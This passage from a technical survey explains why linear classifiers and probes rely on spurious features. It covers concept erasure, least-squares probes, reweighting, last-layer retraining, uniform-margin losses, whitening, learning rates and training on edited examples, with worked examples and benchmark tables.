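LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) removes a concept without training a probe. It changes the representation as little as possible while making its average the same for every value of the concept. Once the averages are equal, a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss can predict the concept no better than if it ignored the representation. The method depends on averages and covariances, so the argument about margin points doesn't apply to it.

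In the example with people at (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−3, 6), LEACE succeeds where projection failed. The profession numbers average zero for each gender, so the average representations of the two genders differ only in the gender number. For a concept with two values, LEACE moves representations only along the difference between the averages. It therefore leaves every profession number unchanged, and the clean classifier keeps its 100% accuracy.

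But a correlation in the data as a whole can still cause harm. Suppose both numbers are always +1 or −1 and agree for 90% of people, with the two genders equally common. The average profession number is then 0.8 for one gender and −0.8 for the other. Working through the LEACE formula, a person with profession number m and gender number g moves to

(m − 0.8g, 0)

The profession classifier still gets these people right, but its input now depends on gender, so a clean classifier has again become one that uses gender. A new person with a weaker profession number of 0.5 and a gender number of 1 would move to −0.3, and the classifier would get that person wrong. With a gender number of −1, the person would move to 1.3, and the classifier would be right.

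Any erasure method that equalises the averages across genders has to change the clean classifier's scores. Those scores differ on average between genders only because their professions differ, but after erasure no linear score can differ on average. Such a method therefore fails the check that Kumar and colleagues recommend, at least when the classifier stays fixed.

On this second dataset, null-space projection does better. All four combinations of profession and gender are equally far from the clean probe's boundary, so the max-margin probe depends only on gender and projection leaves profession intact. Margin-based removal is sensitive to the few examples near the boundary, while LEACE is sensitive to the correlation over the whole dataset. Fitting LEACE on people chosen so that the main features have the same average for each gender would avoid this problem, but the first dataset shows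 that the same precaution wouldn't protect a max-margin probe.

### Probes that read what the model does not use

Probes for quantities, such as a year, usually minimise squared error, and they can fail in almost the opposite way. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied least-squares probes with and without a penalty on the size of the weights. If we describe the representation by its principal components, which are uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

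w = (covariance with the target) / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the probe divides by the variance alone. In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by accident, and dividing by a tiny variance can turn that accident into a large weight.

In a least-squares probe trained on 8,000 examples with a target of variance 1, a useful direction with variance 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target gets a weight of 0.25. A useless direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1, more than four times as large. With a ridge penalty of λ = 10,000, the useful direction's weight falls to 0.19 and the useless direction's to about 0.0001.

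Emneby and colleagues tested this on two models. In a small transformer trained to predict the output of a random process with three hidden states, they trained probes for the probability of each state. In Llama-2-7B, they probed for the birth year of 8,000 named people, then replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved to match. They used Distributed Alignment Search, which chooses a direction by how well such replacements work, as a reference.

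| Model | Method | Error when reading the target | Error after intervening | Angle to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | With penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | Reference | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | With penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
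| Llama-2-7B | Reference | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The plain least-squares probe read the target most accurately on both models, but intervening along its direction did almost nothing. On Llama-2-7B, the error after intervening was 13.7, the same as without intervening. Testing on held-out examples revealed the problem on that model, because the probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The same test missed it on the small transformer, where the plain probe was still about ten times more accurate on held-out examples than the penalised one.

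Sampling accidents can't explain the small covariances in the small transformer, since its dataset contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Emneby and colleagues don't establish where those covariances come from. Nearly 92% of the probe's squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, so small that the probe may have been amplifying rounding error.

This seems to contradict Bombari and Mondelli's finding that a penalty makes a regression model rely more on spurious features, but both results follow from the same formula. A penalty shifts weight from low-variance directions to high-variance ones, so it helps when the misleading directions vary little and hurts when they vary a lot, as a large background does. Max-margin training already favors small weights, so it typically errs by relying on misleading directions that vary a lot. The theory of Emneby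 and colleagues also covers only continuous targets, whereas most probes are classifiers.

Their evidence that the penalty helps is weaker than their evidence that leaving it out causes problems. They chose the penalty's strength based on how well interventions worked, so the good results in the table partly reflect that choice. Even with this tuning, the Llama-2-7B probe removed only about half of the intervention error.

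Recent evidence on classification probes mostly concerns whether they still work when the input changes. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers to medical exam questions inside four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one, fell by about 0.10 when the questions were rewritten as patients' questions, clinical notes or casual messages. It fell by 0.03 on unfamiliar medical specialties, and by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other exam collections.

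The comparison somewhat favours the rewritten questions, because Mishra and colleagues picked the model's best layer separately for each writing style but kept one layer for the other collections. Still, a drop of 0.21 between two sets of medical exam questions suggests that the probe partly relies on features of the dataset it was trained on. A difference-of-means probe was about as accurate as the penalised logistic probe, which agrees with Marks and Tegmark's finding on accuracy. Mishra and colleagues compared the two probes only as classifiers, so their results don't show which direction the models use.

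## Which changes to training reduce the reliance?

The max-margin classifier depends on which examples are in the training set and how large each feature is, and gradient descent approaches it only under losses that keep falling as the correct class's score rises. Researchers have tried changing each of these, as well as the learning rate and the spurious feature itself. Some of these remedies require a background label for every training photograph. Others train without these labels but still need some of them to choose good settings.

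### Reweighting examples and removing them

One response to a rare group is to count its examples more heavily in the loss. For waterbirds on land to count as much in total as landbirds on land, each one needs about 62 times the weight. With the exponential loss, giving an example a weight of c has a simple effect:

c × e^(−s) = e^(−(s − ln c))

Weighting the example by c is equivalent to lowering its score s by ln c, which is about 4.1 here. That is a large change early in training, when scores are near zero. But on separable data, scores grow without limit while the 4.1 stays fixed, so the weighting eventually has no effect on the direction of the weight vector. Sagawa and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding a penalty on the length of the weight vector. As they shrink the penalty towards zero, the classifiers trained with and without reweighting both approach the max-margin classifier.

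Reweighting corrects a statistical skew. In the four-point dataset, where 90% of the backgrounds agreed with the label, gradient descent left a spurious weight of about 1.10. If both groups have equal weight in the loss, the spurious weight stays at zero from the first step. But reweighting can't correct a geometric skew, because it doesn't move the points.

Subsampling randomly discards examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. This can change the max-margin classifier because some of the discarded examples may be margin points. If the groups differed only in size, subsampling makes them interchangeable, so training no longer systematically gives the background a positive weight. Subsampling doesn't help if the minority is easier for some other reason. The bird example with points at (1, 2) and (5, −2) already has groups of equal size, and its max-margin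 classifier still weights bird and background equally.

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods on CelebA. Subsampling kept only 3.4% of the training set, or about 5,500 portraits.

| Training method | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, subsampling | 88.9% | 84.9% |
| Smallest network, reweighting | 88.7% | 74.4% |

Large networks trained with reweighting scored below 40% on the worst group. With subsampling, larger models did better on both measures across CelebA, Waterbirds and the artificial data.

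The drawback of subsampling is that it discards data. Take the earlier example with 1,000 features, 1,000 training examples and a minority of ten, in which the main feature was perfect. Subsampling leaves 20 examples, and a classifier can now memorise them all with only small weights on the noise. If we ignore overlaps between the noise vectors, the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight and the bird a weight of only 0.02. Its accuracy on new examples is about 56% in both groups, so it no longer relies on the background but has barely learned to recognise the bird. Puli and colleagues also warn that models overfit more easily after subsampling.

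Both methods need a group label for every training example, so someone must already know what the spurious feature is and have recorded it.

### Retraining the last layer

A pretrained network may already represent the bird well, and only its last layer may use that information badly. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits a new last layer to a group-balanced subsample of the validation set. The network never trained on those examples, so it can't have memorised them. DFR needs group labels only for the validation set, and fitting one linear layer takes much less data than training a whole network.

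*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reran DFR alongside group DRO, which uses group labels during training to focus on whichever group has the highest loss. All methods started from the same kind of pretrained network and used the same optimiser. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over three runs. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are spurious features. One version of Spawrious pairs each class with one background, and the other pairs groups of classes with groups of backgrounds.

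| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 86.3% | 92.2% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 87.6% | 89.9% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 80.5% | 86.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 80.1% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 40.2% | 44.1% |

DFR did best on four of the five, but it depends on the smallest group being large enough. In the Waterbirds validation set used by Holstege and colleagues, that group has 13 photographs, so a balanced subsample can contain only 52.

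With several spurious features, the smallest group may have no training examples. Alavi trained networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs in photographs with four added features: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each feature agreed with the label 95% of the time, so all four disagreed with it in about one photograph in 160,000, and the training set had only 8,000. DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 43.6%, while the animals alone were enough for about 73%.

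A new last layer can't use information that the earlier layers don't supply. In the same experiment, Alavi randomised all four added features in the images. Retraining only the last layer on these images gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave about 71%, so the original network had evidently learned little about the animals. On a version of Waterbirds, where the network was pretrained, retraining only the last layer on edited images recovered most of the gain.

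### Losses that discourage high scores

The logistic loss always falls as an example's score rises, even if the classifier already gets that example right by a wide margin. A classifier that relies on the background gives majority examples higher scores than minority ones, and the loss doesn't penalize the difference. Puli and colleagues therefore propose losses that push all scores towards the same value. They call this uniform margins, because equal scores mean equal distances from the boundary.

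Their Theorem 2 uses the same model as before, in which each example consists of a background of size B, a perfect main feature and d − 2 noise features. If there are more training examples than features and a linear classifier gives every training example the same positive score b, then with probability 1 its weights are

w = (0, b, 0, …, 0)

The solution uses only the main feature. Each example gives one equation for the d weights, and a weight of b on the main feature and zero on the others satisfies them all. With more examples than features, the equations almost surely have no other solution.

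To produce uniform margins, Puli and colleagues modify the logistic loss in four ways. The first, σ-damp, multiplies the score s by a factor that shrinks as the score grows:

loss = log(1 + e^(−r)), where r = s × (1 − σ(s/T))

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and T is a constant set by the user. The damped score r rises with s to a maximum, then falls back towards zero. The loss is lowest at s ≈ 1.28T. (Puli and colleagues give 0.278T, but that is the value of r at this point.) With T = 1, the lowest loss is 0.56, and an example with a score of 10 has a loss of 0.69, about the same as one with a score of zero.

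The other three losses work as follows:

- **σ-stitch** uses the logistic loss up to a threshold u. Above it, the loss treats a score of s as 2u − s, so higher scores cost more.
- **marg-log** adds λ log(1 + s²) to the logistic loss.
- **Spectral decoupling (SD)** adds λs². The paper on gradient starvation had already introduced this penalty for a different reason.

In the simulation with 300 features, where ordinary training scored below 40% on the test set, σ-damp brought the accuracy close to 100%.

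Puli and colleagues tested the losses on benchmarks in 2023, comparing them with two methods that first train an ordinary model and use its behaviour to guess each example's group. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives more weight to the examples that the first model gets wrong. Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) trains a second model to represent examples of the same class similarly even when their guessed groups differ.

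Each cell in the table gives two figures for worst-group test accuracy. For the first, the researchers chose the settings and the stopping time using group labels in the validation set. For the second, they used only class labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8%, 57.5% | 70.8%, 69.1% | 60.1%, 60.7% |
| JTT | 75.2%, 53.3% | 71.7%, 71.7% | 69.9%, 53.4% |
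| CNC | 81.1%, 67.8% | 68.0%, 60.0% | 68.8%, 61.4% |
| σ-damp | 79.4%, 70.8% | 78.6%, 74.8% | 69.6%, 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1%, 76.7% | 75.9%, 74.5% | 67.8%, 66.0% |
| marg-log | 82.8%, 74.2% | 78.2%, 77.9% | 68.4%, 66.8% |
| SD | 81.4%, 70.3% | 80.5%, 78.7% | 69.9%, 67.8% |

The new losses are most useful when there are no group labels. In that setting, all four beat every other method on all three datasets. With group labels, they do clearly better than JTT and CNC only on Waterbirds. They are also faster than JTT and CNC. An epoch on CelebA took about 20 minutes, as in ordinary training, while JTT averaged 80 minutes and CNC 180.

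But each figure comes from only two runs, and ordinary training on CelebA had a standard deviation of 9.4 points when tuned with group labels. The new losses also had separate settings for each class, which gave the researchers more to tune.

The theory explains these results only in part. It requires more examples than features, while large networks usually have far more parameters than examples. Many classifiers can then give every training example the same score, including some that use the background and memorise the minority. Puli and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, may help select a better classifier. Some comments in CivilComments also have ambiguous labels, so the dataset may not have a perfect main feature.

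A loss that equalises the scores can fail even when the main feature is perfect, if that feature's size varies. In the bird example with points at (1, 2) and (5, −2), the linear classifier with uniform margins is the tilted one, which weights bird and background equally. The loss would therefore favour the classifier it is supposed to prevent. A nonlinear network could avoid this by first converting the bird's number into +1 or −1, but a linear probe can't.

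### Whitening the features

Whitening makes the features uncorrelated and equal in variance, which removes the advantage that high-variance features have in max-margin training. It can be applied before fitting any linear probe, without knowing which feature is spurious.

Holstege and colleagues show that whitening is closely related to uniform margins. If the features average zero, fitting a max-margin classifier to whitened data is equivalent to this problem:

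minimise over w: the average of sₙ², subject to sₙ ≥ 1 for every n

where sₙ is the score of example n. If some classifier can give every example a score of exactly 1, the solution does so. Otherwise, the objective penalises scores above the required minimum. In Puli and colleagues' model with fewer features than examples, this gives the clean classifier. Spectral decoupling is related too. For a linear model with centred data, it is equivalent to logistic regression on whitened data with a penalty on the squared length of the weights.

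Holstege and colleagues also consider data with more noise features than examples, where the main and spurious features are themselves noisy. They prove that as the dataset grows, the contributions of the two features approach limits that don't depend on the size of the background. Suppose the background agrees with the label 90% of the time. If both features have a noise variance of 0.01, the bird contributes 0.97 to a typical majority example's score and the background contributes 0.02. If the noise variance is 1, they contribute 0.40 and 0.24. Whitening removes the effect of the background's size, but the classifier still uses the background when the bird alone is unreliable.

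In September 2026, Holstege and colleagues reported benchmark tests in which they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, then fitted a logistic regression probe to the final representation. They chose the penalty on the weights using class labels alone. On Waterbirds, averaged over ten runs, whitening gave worst-group accuracy 13.5 percentage points higher than no preprocessing and 23.6 points higher than standardisation, which rescales each feature without removing the correlations between features. Whitening also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

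Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds. The other combinations with existing methods mostly showed no significant difference, perhaps because those methods had already reduced the reliance on high-variance features.

Whitening helps only if the spurious feature is the one with high variance, and Holstege and colleagues caution that this isn't always true. They suggest that negation words in MultiNLI may not be a high-variance feature and may even be needed to judge some sentence pairs.

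The bird example shows how whitening can cause harm. Suppose the background is four times weaker, so the hard waterbird over water is at (1, 0.5) and the obvious one over land is at (5, −0.5). The ordinary max-margin classifier gives the background half as much weight as the bird, and it correctly classifies a hard waterbird over land at (1, −0.5). After whitening, the classifier gives both training waterbirds a score of exactly 1, which requires weights of 1/3 on the bird and 4/3 on the background. It now misclassifies that hard waterbird over land, because whitening removed the advantage that the bird feature had from its higher variance.

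Whitening also works less well when the number of noise features is close to the number of examples. The data then vary very little in some directions, and whitening stretches them along those directions until the classifier can use them to memorise examples. Low-variance directions caused a similar problem for the least-squares probes. According to the limiting formulas, with a noise variance of 0.01 in both features, accuracy on new minority examples is nearly 100% when there are 20% more noise features than examples, but about 83% when there are only 1% more. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by using a method that makes extreme variance estimates less extreme, though it made no significant difference on the three benchmarks.

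### Learning rate and weight decay

Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy under ordinary training on CelebA varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. They suggest that large values of both make training unstable, which stops the scores from growing and so has an effect similar to that of their new losses.

Their evidence is a comparison of two runs. The run with the larger learning rate and weight decay reached 72.8%, about 20 points more than the other. At its best epoch, the loss was about 0.4 for both the majority and the minority, on training and test data. A logistic loss of 0.4 corresponds to a score of about 0.7, so the scores were low and similar across groups. In the other run, the minority had a higher loss than the majority. This fits the explanation, but learning rate and weight decay changed together, so the comparison can't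 separate their effects. The researchers also used group labels to select the best epoch.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues studied the learning rate more systematically in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). They trained networks ranging from small fully connected ones to wide ResNets on artificial datasets as well as Waterbirds and CelebA. In one dataset, each image had a dim digit that determined the label and a brighter digit that agreed with it in 97.5% of the training images. Networks trained with a high learning rate relied more on the dim digit and less on the bright one than networks trained with a low learning rate. Large learning rates helped across datasets, architectures and optimisers.

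Barsbey and colleagues link the benefit to confident mistakes on minority examples. Under the logistic loss, an example with a score of −5 has about 150 times as much influence on the next step as one with a score of 5. If large steps make the network confidently wrong about the minority, those few examples can dominate the gradient and push the network towards the main feature. Puli and colleagues give a different explanation, emphasising that scores stay low and similar. Both effects could occur at different stages of training.

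The theory for linear models doesn't imply that changing the learning rate or adding weight decay will reduce reliance on the spurious feature. On separable data, every sufficiently small learning rate leads to the same max-margin direction, so within that range the learning rate affects only how close training gets to that direction. Weight decay isn't reliable by itself, since penalties on the weights helped little or made things worse in Puli and colleagues' linear simulation with 800 features.

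Changing these settings takes no extra effort and no knowledge of the spurious feature, but choosing good values may require that knowledge. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that ordinary training reached 72.8% worst-group accuracy when tuned with group labels, but 57.5% when tuned with class labels. Barsbey and colleagues also assume that the main feature is perfectly informative, so their results apply less to data where it isn't.

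### Training on edited examples

If someone can change the background of a photograph without changing the bird, they can train the classifier to give the same answer for both versions. This addresses the reliance directly, but it requires deciding which changes should not affect the answer.

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, propose a method called AutoACER that estimates this from the data. Two of them also worked on the earlier study of probes and concept removal. AutoACER has two stages:

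1. Estimate the causal effect of each recorded attribute on the label, meaning how much the label would change on average if only that attribute changed.
2. Train the classifier so that changing the attribute changes its output by the same amount.

The training loss is

task loss + R × Σ over attributes of (change in output − estimated effect)²

where R sets the strength of the penalty. An attribute with an estimated effect of zero should leave the output unchanged. One with a large effect can keep its influence, so nobody has to sort the attributes into spurious and main ones in advance.

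The estimates may be wrong, especially when an attribute is strongly correlated with the label. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear model, the estimates only have to rank the features correctly. In this version, the penalty on each feature's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its estimated effect. If the estimates are 0.5 for the bird and 0.3 for the background, whose true effect is zero, the penalties are 2 and 3.3 per unit of weight. For a weight vector of length 1, the clean classifier has a penalty of 2, while equal weights on bird and background give about 3.8. A large enough R therefore favours the clean classifier even though the estimate for the background is far from zero. If the ranking were reversed, the penalty would favour the background.

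AutoACER needs training data labeled with the attributes, along with versions of each input that have those attributes changed. On three datasets, including Twitter-AAE, Kumar and colleagues report that it reduced reliance on spurious attributes more than earlier methods did, with similar or better accuracy. They measured reliance by how much the prediction changes when the attribute changes, which is close to what AutoACER is trained to control.

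In practice, edits may cover only some of the spurious features. Alavi analyses a linear model with a main feature of strength a and several spurious features of strengths b₁, b₂ and so on. Editing replaces some of the spurious features with random signs. In the max-margin version, every other spurious feature always agrees with the label in training. The signed points then all have the same main feature and the same unedited spurious features, while the edited ones vary. If the edited values can average to zero, the nearest point of the convex hull to the origin has zero in those positions, so the max-margin classifier ignores them. It gives each remaining feature a weight proportional to its strength, and a new example's score is proportional to

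a² ± b₁² ± b₂² ± …

with one term for each unedited feature and a minus sign where that feature disagrees with the label.

Suppose the bird has strength 1, and the background and a watermark on the photograph each have strength 2. The table gives the scores before we divide them by the length of the weight vector.

| New photograph | No editing | Background edited in training | Both edited in training |
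|---|---|---|---|
| Background and watermark agree with the label | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Only the background disagrees | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Only the watermark disagrees | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Both disagree | −7 | −3 | 1 |

Editing the background raises the lowest score from −7 to −3. But it causes a new mistake when only the watermark disagrees, because the background no longer helps outweigh the misleading watermark. Editing both features corrects every case, though this isn't always necessary. If the main feature's squared strength exceeds the sum of the squared strengths of the unedited spurious features, the classifier gets every combination right.

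Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with a background and a watermark. Without editing, worst-group accuracy was 66.5%. Editing the background raised it to 93.4%, but accuracy on photographs where only the watermark disagreed fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Editing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Edits can also change the main feature by accident. If an edit turns a waterbird into a landbird but the label stays the same, the signed point has a main feature of −a instead of a. Averaging this point with a correct edit whose edited features have the opposite values cancels the main feature and the edited features. Only the unedited spurious features remain, so the max-margin classifier relies on them entirely. In one of Alavi's simulations, one bad edit among 1,000 examples brought worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 steps of gradient descent.

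This extreme result occurs only if every unedited spurious feature agrees with the label throughout the training set. A single genuine example that disagrees restores some weight on the main feature. But when only the backgrounds of photographs were edited, bad edits in 5% of cases lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi recommends auditing a small random sample of the accepted edits and using regularisation instead of training until the model fits every edited example.

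Alavi discloses using AI tools to help develop the theory and draft the proofs, but the max-margin results are short enough to check by hand. The practical evidence is mixed. Waterbirds images combine separate birds and backgrounds, so exact edits were possible. With these edits, worst-group accuracy reached 94.0%, slightly above the 92.2% for DFR. With edits made by generative models, it was 80.0%. On CelebA, generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly below ordinary training. The generated edits rarely damaged the main object, but they often failed to change the spurious feature. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits switched the background to the other type.
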